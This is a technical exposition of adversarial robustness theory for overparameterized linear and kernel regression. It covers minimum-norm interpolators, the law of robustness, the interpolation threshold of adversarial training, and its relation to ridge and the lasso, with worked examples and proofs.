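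A short argument explains why fitting noise in small inputs takes large weights. Let ξ_i be the noise in example i, and let ν be any weights that reproduce it, so that x_i·ν = ξ_i for every i. Multiplying by ξ_i and summing gives Σξ_i² = ν·(Σξ_i x_i), and the definition of the dual norm then gives

‖ν‖_* ≥ Σξ_i² / ‖Σξ_i x_i‖.

Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer (2020), in *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers*, prove this bound and a matching type of upper bound. Their title refers to robustness to possibly adversarial errors in the training outputs, not to attacks on new inputs. In ℓ2, the numerator is about nσ² and the denominator is about the square root of the product of nσ² and the total variance of the inputs. If the total variance is small compared with nσ², the weights must be large.

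Choosing a different exact linear fit does not help. The minimum-norm interpolator has the smallest ℓ2 norm of any exact fit, so if its norm diverges, the ℓ2 norm of every other exact fit does too. The same holds under ℓ∞ attacks, because the ℓ1 norm is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm.

Without noise, the minimum-norm interpolator is a projection of β₀, so its ℓ2 norm is at most ‖β₀‖₂, and an ℓ2 attack can shift its predictions no more than it can shift the true function's. Hao and Zhang conclude that the vulnerability comes from fitting noise. This conclusion holds only for ℓ2 attacks, because under ℓ∞ attacks even an interpolator of noiseless labels can be far more vulnerable than the true weights, as in the earlier example with a single relevant feature.

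### Adding a ridge penalty

Ridge regression can reduce this problem by fitting the noisy labels less exactly. It minimizes the average squared error plus κ‖β‖₂², so a larger penalty κ gives smaller weights. In the example with n = 100, setting κ = 0.05 lowers the squared norm from 21 to about 1.5 and raises the excess standard risk only from 0.004 to about 0.005. An attack with δ = 0.2 can then shift a prediction by 0.24, close to the 0.2 shift possible with the true weights. Letting κ shrink like 1/√n keeps both the standard and robust risks under control as n grows.

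Hao and Zhang's second theorem describes problems in which no such penalty exists. Under further conditions, every choice of κ > 0 satisfies

(standard risk at κ) / (‖β₀‖₂² × standard risk at κ = 0) + (adversarial risk at κ) / δ² → ∞.

The proof divides the penalties into ranges. Up to κ = T/n, the penalty is too weak to remove much of the stored noise, and the norm diverges as before. Once κ reaches the largest eigenvalue, the penalty shrinks even the strongest part of the signal, and the standard risk no longer tends to zero. Between these values, the proof bounds the product of the standard risk and the squared norm from below, so lowering the norm enough to stop its divergence makes the standard risk much larger than the interpolator's.

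This is weaker than it may sound, because the theorem compares the standard risk at κ with the interpolator's standard risk, which itself tends to zero. The theorem rules out achieving robustness without slowing convergence, but it leaves open a penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded while the standard risk still tends to zero, only more slowly.

The further conditions are also restrictive. They require the eigenvalues and the true weights to decay slowly, so that no clear cutoff separates signal from noise, and they limit the noise relative to the signal. The example above violates them because all of its signal lies in one direction. One of Hao and Zhang's examples has eigenvalues 1/i for i up to exp(n^(3/4)), which for n = 100 means about 50 trillion features. They acknowledge that if the eigenvalues or the true weights decay fast, a model that uses only the leading directions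 can be both accurate and robust, but they object that practitioners do not know how many directions to keep. In a linear model, though, the closed form gives the exact attacked error on held-out data, which could guide that choice.

Hao and Zhang describe ridge regression as a variant of adversarial training in this setting. However, the adversarial loss puts the norm inside the squared error, while ridge regression adds a squared-norm penalty outside it, so the theorem does not directly cover adversarial training.

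### The law of robustness

These results appear to conflict with a well-known argument that large models are good for robustness. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered models with p parameters and d-dimensional inputs. They proved that any model whose training error is below the noise level by a fixed amount must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about

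√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. A fit whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded therefore needs roughly nd parameters, d times as many as an exact fit alone requires.

The law assumes noisy labels, parameters of moderate size, and isoperimetry. Isoperimetry means that a function with Lipschitz constant L rarely strays much further than L/√d from its average, as happens for Gaussian inputs of typical length 1. If the labels are randomly +1 or −1, at least one of the two values is far from the function's average, and the function matches that label with probability at most about exp(−d/L²) per example. It therefore matches all n labels with probability at most about exp(−nd/L²). A class with p parameters contains roughly exp(p) functions that differ appreciably, so one of them can be expected to fit only if p is at least about nd/L², which gives the law when solved for L.

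The law sets a lower bound on sensitivity, so a smooth fit needs many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters can be enough, by constructing a function with a smooth bump around each training input. This construction proves that a smooth fit exists in one class of models, but not that other classes contain one or that training would find it.

In a linear model, each added feature adds both a parameter and an input dimension, so p = d and the bound is √n however many features there are. Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, conclude that linear regression cannot be robust when it interpolates. This agrees with the isotropic case, where the norm of the weights levels off at a value proportional to √n after the features are divided by √p.

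Hao and Zhang write that the work of Bubeck and coauthors would have led to the conjecture that overparameterization with benign overfitting also helps robustness. Hao and Zhang's theorem refutes that conjecture, but it doesn't contradict the law of robustness, because Bubeck and Sellke claim only that overparameterization is necessary, not that it is sufficient. They also suggest stopping training at the noise level to avoid needing large models. The law has little bearing on the covariances in Hao and Zhang's theorem anyway. When one direction has variance 1, the inputs are far from isoperimetric at the scale the law needs, and its bound for a linear model falls to about √(n/p), which is less than 1.

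Whether more parameters help depends on the model. Bombari and colleagues studied random features, a model that passes the input through a fixed random layer and trains only the output weights. For common activation functions and inputs of high enough dimension, its sensitivity grows at least as fast as n^(1/6) however overparameterized it is, even when the law would permit a robust fit. They also studied the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a wide network by a function linear in its parameters. With an even activation function, this model attains the law's lower bound and is robust once p exceeds roughly nd. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) relaxes the law's assumptions on the inputs and the independence of the examples, but still gives a lower bound on sensitivity.

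### Interpolators that need not be linear

Peng and Yang proved that fitting noisy labels exactly harms robustness even if a nonlinear model confines the noise to tiny neighbourhoods of the training points. Their bound on adversarial risk holds for every estimator that interpolates, whatever algorithm or architecture produced it.

They assume that the inputs lie in the cube [0, 1]^d, with a density bounded above and away from zero, and that the noise is Gaussian. The true function has smoothness s in the Hölder sense, which for s up to 1 means that its value changes by at most a constant times the distance raised to the power s. The dimension d stays fixed as n grows, and the risk is the worst case over all such functions. Without the requirement to interpolate, the best achievable adversarial risk is of order

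δ^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The first term is the unavoidable effect of the attack, and the second is the usual cost of learning from n noisy examples.

Exact fitting adds another term. If a training input lies within distance δ of the new input, the attacker can move the new input onto it, where an interpolator must return the noisy label. The extra cost is the expected square of the largest noise value among the training points within reach. The number of these points is of order nδ^d, and this number determines the rate:

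- When nδ^d tends to zero, the extra term is of order nδ^d, the chance that any training point is within reach.
- When δ is of order n^(−1/d) or larger, the adversarial risk no longer tends to zero.
- When nδ^d exceeds a constant times log n, the risk grows like log(nδ^d). Eventually, always predicting zero does better.

More data therefore makes an interpolator less robust to a fixed attack budget, because more noisy points lie close enough for an attacker to exploit. Peng and Yang call this the curse of sample size. The same rates hold for approximate fits whose largest training error is at most a small multiple of the noise level. The extra loss of robustness disappears only if the estimator is allowed training errors of about √(log n) times the noise level, which is comparable to the largest noise value in the sample.

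In their simulations with one input variable, they compared a local polynomial smoother with an interpolating kernel method known to attain the optimal standard rate. With 80 examples and the true function x³ − x, an attack with δ = 0.05 raised the smoother's median error from 0.072 to 0.158 and the interpolator's from 0.093 to 0.827. For another function, with δ = 0.1, going from 80 to 300 examples reduced the smoother's error under attack from 0.191 to 0.121 but increased the interpolator's from 1.233 to 2.246.

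Peng and Yang also trained a neural network to predict cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower, using 300 cars. Between epochs 30 and 1,000, the median test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Under an ℓ∞ attack with δ = 0.1, on inputs scaled to [0, 1], it rose from 1.313 to 3.042, though the error at epoch 1,000 varied widely between random splits of the data. The experiment fits the theory but does not isolate noise as the cause, since longer training also changes other properties of the network.

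The rates do not transfer directly to a linear model with more features than examples. If d is fixed and n grows, a linear model on the raw inputs eventually cannot interpolate. When d exceeds n, the critical budget n^(−1/d) is large. For n = 100 and d = 1,000 it is 0.995, almost the full side of the cube. An attacker with a small budget cannot reach a training point in such a space, but can still exploit the noise a linear model has fitted, because that noise affects predictions along whole directions. Peng and Yang point out that Hao and Zhang examined only one interpolator, but this is not a gap among linear models, since that interpolator has the smallest norm.

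The rates do apply to models that are linear in many features computed from a few inputs, such as kernel regression. Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, prove that the adversarial risk of the minimum-norm interpolator diverges for the neural tangent kernel in fixed dimension. Hao and Zhang had extended their first theorem to two-layer networks in this regime, but Hou and colleagues object that the assumptions on the true function effectively reduce the network to a linear model. They also prove divergence for a kernel with a narrow spike, which was designed to make exact fitting harmless when there is no attack. Gradient-based training of the neural tangent kernel does attain the best possible adversarial rate if it is stopped early.

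## Regression with a small budget: adversarial training picks the minimum-norm interpolator

Ribeiro and colleagues proved in 2023 that in overparameterized linear regression, adversarial training with a budget below a certain positive threshold still fits every training example exactly, even though fitting noisy outputs exactly can leave a linear model exposed to attacks. Among the exact fits, it picks the one with the smallest dual norm.

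Under ℓ2 attacks, adversarial training with a small budget picks the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator, the same model that ordinary gradient descent from zero finds without an attack. Under ℓ∞ attacks, it picks the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator, which ordinary gradient descent generally does not find.

### The threshold

Suppose the rows of X are linearly independent and the outputs are not all zero. Adversarial training minimises

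F(β) = (1/n) Σ_i (|y_i − x_i·β| + δ‖β‖_*)².

Let β̂ be the minimum dual-norm interpolator. The theorem also uses a second optimisation problem, the dual of the one that defines β̂. It has one variable α_i for each training example:

maximise α·y subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1.

If α̂ solves this problem, then β̂ minimises F for a positive budget δ exactly when

δ ≤ δ̄ = 1/(n‖α̂‖_∞),

where ‖α̂‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry of α̂. The number δ̄ is the interpolation threshold budget. At δ = 0 every interpolator minimises F, so even a tiny positive budget is enough to single out the smallest one.

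The two problems have the same optimal value. For any interpolator β and any α that satisfies the constraint,

α·y = α·Xβ = (Xᵀα)·β ≤ ‖Xᵀα‖ ‖β‖_* ≤ ‖β‖_*,

so the dual value can never exceed the norm of an interpolator. Strong duality, a standard result for convex problems like this one, says that the best values meet, which gives α̂·y = ‖β̂‖_*. When the dual has a single solution, α̂_i is also the rate at which the smallest possible norm changes as y_i changes. Examples with a large |α̂_i| are expensive to fit, and the most expensive one sets the threshold.

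For ℓ2 attacks the dual solution is α̂ = (XXᵀ)⁻¹y / ‖β̂‖₂, so

δ̄ = ‖β̂‖₂ / (n‖(XXᵀ)⁻¹y‖_∞).

For ℓ∞ attacks, finding α̂ means solving a linear program. In both cases, doubling all the inputs doubles the threshold, but doubling all the outputs doesn't change it. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) obtains the same loss for kernel models by letting the attacker perturb the kernel's features instead of the raw inputs. The ℓ2 formula then holds with the kernel matrix in place of XXᵀ.

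### Proof from the subgradient

F is convex but has kinks, so the proof uses subgradients, which are the slopes of the planes that touch a convex function from below. A point minimises a convex function exactly when zero is one of the subgradients there. The absolute value |r| has slope −1 for r < 0 and +1 for r > 0, and its subgradients at r = 0 are all the numbers from −1 to 1. The subgradients of the dual norm at β̂ are the vectors g with ‖g‖ ≤ 1 and g·β̂ = ‖β̂‖_*.

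1. The vector Xᵀα̂ is a subgradient of the norm at β̂. The dual constraint gives ‖Xᵀα̂‖ ≤ 1, and (Xᵀα̂)·β̂ = α̂·y = ‖β̂‖_*.
2. At β̂ every residual y_i − x_i·β̂ is zero, so every bracket in F equals δ‖β̂‖_*. By the chain rule, the subgradients of F at β̂ are the vectors 2δ‖β̂‖_* (δg − Xᵀs/n), where g is any subgradient of the norm and each s_i is any number from −1 to 1.
3. With g = Xᵀα̂, the bracket becomes Xᵀ(δα̂ − s/n), which is zero if s = nδα̂.
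4. This choice of s is allowed if nδ|α̂_i| ≤ 1 for every i, which is the condition δ ≤ δ̄.

For the converse, suppose β̂ minimises F at some positive budget δ. Then some allowed s and g satisfy g = Xᵀs/(nδ). The vector α = s/(nδ) meets the dual constraint and has α·y = g·β̂ = ‖β̂‖_*, so it solves the dual problem. Its entries are at most 1/(nδ) in absolute value. If the dual solution is unique, then α = α̂, so δ ≤ δ̄.

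The dual solution is always unique under ℓ2 attacks but may not be under ℓ∞ attacks, because the ℓ1 norm has many subgradients at a vector with zero entries. When there are several dual solutions, the theorem holds if α̂ is the one with the smallest ℓ∞ norm. Ribeiro and colleagues skip this point in their proof by writing every subgradient of the norm as Xᵀα̂, when in general only some subgradients have that form.

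### What the kink does

Expanding the square shows where the exact fit comes from. For an example with residual r, the attacked loss is

r² + 2δ‖β‖_*|r| + δ²‖β‖_*².

Suppose the weights move slightly away from β̂ to reduce their norm. The first term barely changes, because r² is flat at r = 0. The middle term rises in proportion to δ|r|, and the last term falls in proportion to δ². When δ is small enough, the rise is larger than the fall, so the exact fit has the lower loss.

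The threshold is the exchange rate between the two. Let m be the average absolute residual of some other weight vector β. Since ‖Xᵀα̂‖ ≤ 1,

‖β‖_* ≥ (Xᵀα̂)·β = α̂·y − Σ_i α̂_i(y_i − x_i·β) ≥ ‖β̂‖_* − m/δ̄.

Lowering the norm by one unit therefore costs at least δ̄ in average absolute error, while it reduces the attacker's shift by only δ. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, so

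F(β) ≥ (m + δ‖β‖_*)² ≥ (δ‖β̂‖_* + m(1 − δ/δ̄))² for δ ≤ δ̄.

This gives a second proof that β̂ is a minimiser up to the threshold. It also shows that, strictly below δ̄, every minimiser fits the data exactly, because any weight vector with m > 0 has a higher loss than β̂.

### Two examples, and how abrupt the change is

Suppose there is one training example, with ‖x‖₂ = 1 and y = 1, and an ℓ2 attack with budget δ. Any part of β orthogonal to x adds to the norm without improving the fit, so the best weights have the form β = ax. The square root of the loss is then |1 − a| + δ|a|, which is piecewise linear in a, with slope −1 − δ for a < 0, δ − 1 for 0 < a < 1, and 1 + δ for a > 1. If δ < 1, the middle slope is negative and the minimum is at a = 1, which fits the example exactly. If δ > 1, the middle slope is positive and the minimum is at a = 0, where all the weights are zero. If δ = 1, the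 middle slope is zero and every a from 0 to 1 is a minimiser.

For the two examples x_1 = (1, 0, 0) and x_2 = (0, 2, 0) with y = (1, 1), the weights (1, 0.5, 0) are the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms.

- For ℓ2 attacks, XXᵀ is diagonal with entries 1 and 4, so (XXᵀ)⁻¹y = (1, 0.25). The norm of β̂ is √1.25 ≈ 1.118, and δ̄ = 1.118/(2 × 1) ≈ 0.559.
- For ℓ∞ attacks, the dual problem is to maximise α_1 + α_2 with |α_1| ≤ 1 and |2α_2| ≤ 1. The solution is (1, 0.5), and δ̄ = 1/(2 × 1) = 0.5.

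Lowering each weight separately by a small amount t confirms the ℓ∞ threshold. Lowering the first weight adds an error of t on the first example, but it also lowers the ℓ1 norm by t, which weakens the attack on both examples by δt. This reduces the adversarial loss when 2δt > t, or δ > 0.5. Lowering the second weight adds an error of 2t, because the second input is twice as long, so it reduces the loss only when δ > 1. As δ grows, training therefore stops fitting the first example exactly before the second, because the shorter input needs more weight per unit of output.

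Here the solution changes gradually just above the ℓ∞ threshold instead of jumping. Training keeps the second weight at 0.5 and lowers the first to 0.97 at δ = 0.51 and 0.65 at δ = 0.6. A gradual change is usual with more than one training example, because the solution can jump at δ̄ only if the inequalities in the last proof are equalities for some imperfect fit. That requires all the |α̂_i| to be equal, which is always true with a single training example but rarely with several.

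Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, used the one-point example to explain why the transition into exact fitting is "abrupt". For most datasets, the transition is abrupt only in the sense that the training error reaches exactly zero at a positive budget. They also proposed a simpler condition for an exact fit: δ must be below the smallest nonzero entry of X in absolute value. The two-point example refutes it. The smallest nonzero entry there is 1, but under an ℓ∞ attack with δ = 0.6 the best exact fit has a loss of 0.81, while the weights (0.65, 0.5, 0) have a loss of 0.78. Their similar condition for ℓ2 attacks fails on the same data. They considered the examples one at a time and so missed that a smaller norm weakens the attack on all n examples at once. Their main conclusion, that some positive threshold exists, is still correct,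 since the 2023 theorem proves it differently.

### Ridge and lasso reach the interpolator only in the limit

The lasso is ridge regression with the penalty κ‖β‖₁ in place of κ‖β‖₂². Neither method fits the data exactly at any positive κ, unless the outputs and weights are all zero. Setting the ridge gradient to zero gives Xᵀr = nκβ, where r is the vector of residuals, so if the residuals are all zero, the weights must be too. The same holds for the lasso, where the corresponding condition is Xᵀr = (nκ/2)g and g is a subgradient of the ℓ1 norm at β, which cannot be zero when β is nonzero.

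For a single example with x = (1, 0, …, 0) and y = 1, ridge regression leaves a residual of κ/(1 + κ) and, for κ below 2, the lasso leaves a residual of κ/2. With κ = 0.1, the residuals are 0.09 and 0.05. Adversarial training with δ = 0.1 leaves no residual. As κ goes to zero, the ridge solution converges to the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator. The lasso can have several solutions when p > n, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite a proof that the one found by a standard algorithm, LARS, converges to a minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator.

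Ribeiro and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data with n = 60 examples and p = 200 independent Gaussian features, using five random datasets. As they reduced the penalty, the training error of ridge regression and the lasso fell gradually. Under adversarial training, the error dropped sharply to zero at the δ̄ the formula predicts, for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. They saw the transition at δ̄ on three other kinds of data: features driven by a hidden variable, random nonlinear features of medical data from diabetes patients, and genetic data from wheat.

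The wheat data also show that the choice between the two interpolators can matter without an attack. The 2022 experiments used 252 wheat lines for training. With 1,000 genetic features, the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator predicted a trait of new lines better than the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator. With more features, up to 16,000, the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator did better.

Residuals that are exactly zero cause a practical difficulty for solvers. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, turn adversarially trained regression into a series of ridge regressions with a different weight on each example. The weight on example i is (|r_i| + δ‖β‖_*)/|r_i|, where r_i is the residual from the previous round. This weight grows without bound as the residual goes to zero, which happens below the threshold. They keep the computation stable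 by adding a tiny constant, 10⁻²⁰ in their experiments.

### How small the budget has to be

The dual problem gives a simple upper limit on the threshold. Because ‖β̂‖_* = α̂·y ≤ ‖α̂‖_∞ Σ|y_i|,

δ̄‖β̂‖_* ≤ the average of |y_i|.

An attack at the threshold can therefore shift a training prediction by at most the average size of the outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues also derive bounds on δ̄ that depend only on X. For ℓ2 attacks, for instance, δ̄ is at least the smallest singular value of X divided by n. These bounds can be loose. With n = 60 and p = 200 Gaussian features, the smallest singular value is about 6.4, so the bound guarantees only that δ̄ is at least 0.11.

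For isotropic Gaussian features with p much larger than n, a direct estimate does better. Different inputs are then nearly orthogonal and have squared length close to p, so XXᵀ is close to p times the identity matrix. This gives (XXᵀ)⁻¹y ≈ y/p and ‖β̂‖₂ ≈ ‖y‖₂/√p. Substituting both into the ℓ2 formula gives

δ̄ ≈ √(p/n) × (root mean square of the y_i) / (largest |y_i|).

If the outputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the largest of n is roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations, and

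δ̄ ≈ √(p/n) / √(2 ln n).

For n = 60 and p = 200 this gives 0.64, which is a little high because p is only about three times n. A more careful calculation puts the threshold between about 0.5 and 0.6, depending on how much of the output is noise.

A typical input has length √p, so the threshold is 1/√(2n ln n) of that length for any number of features p. At the threshold, the attacker can shift the output by δ̄‖β̂‖₂, which is about 1/√(2 ln n) of the output's standard deviation.

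| Training examples | Threshold as a share of input length | Shift at the threshold, in output standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.5% | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 0.85% | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 0.23% | 0.23 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.019% | 0.19 |

So the budget must be very small relative to the inputs, and it must shrink as the dataset grows, because giving up the exact fit on one example adds error only to that example, while the smaller norm this allows reduces the adversarial error on all n.

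The same budget is large relative to the outputs, though. With a thousand examples, it shifts each training prediction by more than a quarter of a standard deviation. When p is 100 times n, the threshold for n = 1,000 is about 2.7. A perturbation of that length along the true weights β₀ changes the true signal by 2.7 times the signal's standard deviation. Adversarial training with this budget still returns the model that ordinary gradient descent would have found.

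The threshold can be much lower on other data. In the earlier benign-overfitting example with 100 training examples, the ℓ2 threshold is about 0.04. Adversarial training with any smaller budget gives the same noisy fit, but training against the attack used in that example, with δ = 0.2, would no longer fit the data exactly.

Adversarial training with a small budget is more useful under ℓ∞ attacks. In the earlier example, with 100 training points, 1,000 independent Gaussian features and an output equal to the first feature, the minimum ℓ1-norm interpolator is, with high probability, the true weight vector. One dual solution has entries sign(y_i)/Σ|y_j|, all of the same magnitude, so the threshold is the average of |y_i|, about 0.80. This is the largest value that the upper limit allows, since ‖β̂‖₁ = 1. Adversarial training with any ℓ∞ budget up to about 0.8 can therefore recover the true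 weights exactly, whereas ordinary gradient descent does not. The choice of dual solution matters because y/‖y‖₂², which also solves the dual problem, would give a threshold of only about 0.37.

### A higher threshold does not by itself mean more robustness

In their simulations, Ribeiro and colleagues found that δ̄ grows relative to the typical input size as features are added. They take this as a sign of robustness, reasoning that a model trained against a larger budget should withstand attacks on new data better. To formalise the idea, they bound the gap between the square roots of the adversarial and standard risks. For an attack on new data with budget δ_test,

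√R_adv − √R ≤ (δ_test/δ̄) × √(attacked training loss of β̂ at budget δ̄).

The bound is correct, and at first sight it shrinks as δ̄ grows. But β̂ has no residuals on the training data, so its attacked training loss at budget δ̄ is exactly δ̄²‖β̂‖_*². Taking the square root and multiplying by δ_test/δ̄ leaves

√R_adv − √R ≤ δ_test‖β̂‖_*.

The threshold cancels, leaving the earlier upper bound on the adversarial risk, which holds for any weight vector. Only the norm matters, and it is easier to compute than δ̄.

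An interpolator with a higher threshold can also have a larger norm. Suppose the inputs are still x_1 = (1, 0, 0) and x_2 = (0, 2, 0), and the attacks are ℓ2. If the outputs are (0, 4), the interpolator is (0, 2, 0), with norm 2 and threshold 1. If they are (1, 4), the interpolator is (1, 2, 0), with norm 2.24 and threshold 1.12. The second model has the higher threshold, but an attack with a given budget shifts its predictions further. Rescaling the second pair of outputs to the same length as the first keeps the threshold at 1.12 and reduces the norm to 2.17, which is still above 2.

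In the isotropic simulations, the threshold rises as features are added, but the evidence for robustness to ℓ2 attacks is the falling norm.

The theorem's robustness guarantee covers only the training examples. For every budget up to δ̄, no other linear model has a lower attacked loss on them than β̂.

### Does adversarial training stop regression from interpolating?

Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, write that ℓ2 adversarial training in its usual form prevents regression models from interpolating. This is compatible with the threshold theorem, which uses "interpolating" in a different sense. Donhauser and colleagues explain in an appendix that they mean the attacked training loss cannot reach zero. That is true for any positive budget, since the loss is at least δ²‖β‖_*², so zero loss would require zero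 weights, which fit only zero outputs. The theorem is about the fit to the unperturbed examples, which is exact whenever δ is below δ̄. In the two-point example with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the trained model predicts both outputs perfectly, and its attacked loss is (0.4 × 1.5)² = 0.36.

Donhauser and colleagues expand the attacked loss into the squared error, a ridge penalty with κ = δ², and a term that multiplies the norm by the absolute residuals. They conclude that adversarial training has an effect similar to ridge regression. Below the threshold, however, the last term keeps the fit exact, which ridge regression never does.

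Their experiments show that this difference can increase adversarial risk. With 1,000 noiseless examples, they tested models under ℓ2 attacks that had a budget of 0.4 and left the true output unchanged. Ridge regression with a well-chosen penalty had a lower adversarial risk than the minimum ℓ2-norm interpolator. For data like theirs, δ̄ exceeds 0.4 once p is more than about three times n. Above that ratio, ordinary adversarial training with a budget of 0.4 would return the interpolator, without the improvement that ridge regression offers.

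Peng and Yang also write that adversarially trained models do not interpolate, referring to the asymptotic analysis by Javanmard and colleagues, in which n and p grow together while their ratio and the budget stay fixed. The estimated threshold √(p/n)/√(2 ln n) then tends to zero and eventually falls below any fixed ℓ2 budget, so the statement is right in the limit. But the logarithm grows so slowly that the limit is a poor guide to datasets of ordinary size. With p = 8n and a budget of 0.4, the threshold would fall below the budget only with more than a hundred million examples.

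## Regression with a larger budget: shrinkage, sparsity and the choice of budget

Once the budget exceeds δ̄, adversarially trained regression gives up the exact fit and shrinks the weights, until at a second, larger budget they all reach zero. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that zero weights minimise the attacked loss exactly when

δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / ‖y‖₁.

### From an exact fit to zero weights

A single attack explains this formula. Let v = Xᵀy/‖y‖₁. If ‖v‖ ≤ δ, the attacker can subtract v from every input with a positive output and add v to every input with a negative output. The altered inputs X′ then satisfy X′ᵀy = Xᵀy − ‖y‖₁v = 0, so for any weights

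‖y − X′β‖₂² = ‖y‖₂² + ‖X′β‖₂².

No weights do better than zero against this attack, and the worst attack does at least as much damage. With a smaller budget, moving the weights slightly away from zero in the right direction reduces the training error by more than it strengthens the attack.

In the two-point example, with inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0) and both outputs equal to 1, v is (0.5, 1, 0). Subtracting v from the inputs gives (0.5, −1, 0) and (−0.5, 1, 0). These are opposites with the same output, so a linear model that predicts one of them better predicts the other worse. The largest entry of v is 1 and its Euclidean length is about 1.118, so the weights reach zero at δ = 1 under ℓ∞ attacks and at δ ≈ 1.118 under ℓ2 attacks.

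Minimising the loss by hand gives the whole path between the two budgets for ℓ∞ attacks. The third weight is always zero.

| ℓ∞ budget | First weight | Second weight | Error on first example | Error on second example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 |
| just below 2/3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 |
| just above 2/3 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 4/17 ≈ 0.24 | 1 | 0.53 |
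| 1 and above | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The solution changes gradually except at δ = 2/3, where every point on the line between (0.4, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.3, 0) has the same loss. Above that budget, the model drops the first feature and no longer fits the second example exactly. At δ = 0.75 the model uses one feature and fits neither example.

ℓ∞ attacks produce sparse solutions because the ℓ1 norm has a kink wherever a weight is zero. Moving a weight away from zero strengthens the attack at a constant rate, which can outweigh the improvement in fit. Under ℓ2 attacks, a tiny second weight barely changes the length of a vector that already has a large first weight, so it costs almost nothing. In this example, ℓ2 training keeps both weights nonzero until they reach zero together.

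The weights can reach zero at a budget only a few times the threshold δ̄. For isotropic Gaussian features with p much larger than n and Gaussian outputs, this happens at an ℓ2 budget of about 1.25√(p/n), which is 1.25√(2 ln n) times δ̄. With a thousand examples, the ratio is about 4.7, and an attack of 4% of the typical input length is enough to make zero weights optimal.

*A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) finds the same behaviour at both ends of the path in an adversarial version of principal component analysis, a method that summarises data with a few directions. Holding one block of variables fixed splits the problem into separate adversarial regressions.

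### The cross term

Let m be the average absolute residual. Averaged over all examples, the expanded attacked loss is

F(β) = (average squared residual) + 2δ‖β‖_* m + δ²‖β‖_*².

Ridge regression and the lasso have no counterpart to the middle term, the cross term, which has two effects.

One effect of adversarial training is to penalize large weights more heavily when the model fits badly. With the residuals held fixed, the loss increases with the norm ‖β‖_* at a rate of 2δ(m + δ‖β‖_*), where m is the mean absolute residual. The corresponding rate is κ in the lasso and 2κ‖β‖₂ in ridge regression, and neither depends on the residuals.

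The other effect is the penalty on absolute residuals, which keeps the fit exact below δ̄. Above δ̄, this penalty can still hold some residuals at exactly zero, as it does for the second example in the table until δ reaches 2/3. By contrast, when the lasso's first weight has fallen to 0.4 on the same data, its second weight is 0.35 instead of 0.5, and it fits neither example exactly.

The solutions coincide when the second effect cancels out. Let s be the vector of the signs of the residuals. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that if no residual is zero and Xᵀs = 0, the adversarially trained weights β̂ also minimise

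(average squared residual) + (δ‖β‖_* + s·y/n)²,

where s stays fixed. Matching the slopes of the penalties shows which lasso or ridge problem has the same solution:

- For ℓ∞ attacks, β̂ is a lasso solution with κ = 2δ(m + δ‖β̂‖₁).
- For ℓ2 attacks, β̂ is the ridge solution with κ = δ² + δm/‖β̂‖₂, provided β̂ is not zero.

The equivalent ridge penalty grows without bound as the weights shrink, so ℓ2 adversarial training reaches zero weights at a finite budget, whereas ridge regression weights only approach zero as the penalty grows.

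The condition Xᵀs = 0 holds, for example, if every feature averages zero over the training set, all outputs are positive, and the weights are so small that each prediction stays below its output. All the signs are then +1, so Xᵀs is the sum of the inputs, which is zero. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the condition also holds approximately in large datasets whose inputs are distributed symmetrically around zero. They treat the signs as unrelated to the inputs, which is reasonable when the residuals are mostly noise. But heavy shrinkage leaves part of the signal in the residuals, so their signs depend on the inputs.

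Neither version covers an overparameterized model with linearly independent training inputs, because Xᵀs can then be zero only if s is zero. The close match with ridge and lasso therefore holds mainly for problems with more examples than weights.

Their main illustration uses ten features (age, sex, body mass index, blood pressure and six blood measurements) from 442 diabetes patients to predict how far the disease has progressed. They plotted each weight against the ℓ1 norm of the weights as the budget or the penalty varied. The curves for ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso were almost indistinguishable, even beyond the range where the conditions on the residuals held. Ridge regression and ℓ2 adversarial training also gave similar curves, except that the weights from adversarial training reached zero.

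### A budget that needs no noise estimate

Adversarial training resembles the lasso, but it may have an advantage even when nobody is attacking the model, because a suitable budget does not depend on how noisy the outputs are.

Suppose y = Xβ₀ + ε, where ε is the vector of noise values. The usual theory for the lasso requires a penalty large enough to keep the model from fitting the noise:

κ ≥ 3‖Xᵀε‖_∞ / n.

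The average squared difference between the lasso's predictions and the noiseless outputs, measured on the training inputs, is then at most 8κ‖β₀‖₁. For ℓ∞ adversarial training, Ribeiro and colleagues proved a similar result. If

δ ≥ 3‖Xᵀε‖_∞ / ‖ε‖₁,

the same prediction error is at most

8δ‖β₀‖₁ (‖ε‖₁/n + 10δ‖β₀‖₁).

If the noise doubles, the required lasso penalty doubles but the required budget stays the same, because the noise appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the expression for the budget. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and features no larger than M in absolute value, it is enough to take a lasso penalty κ proportional to Mσ√(log p / n), or a budget δ proportional to M√(log p / n). For large n, the prediction error bounds for both methods are then of order Mσ‖β₀‖₁√(log p / n).

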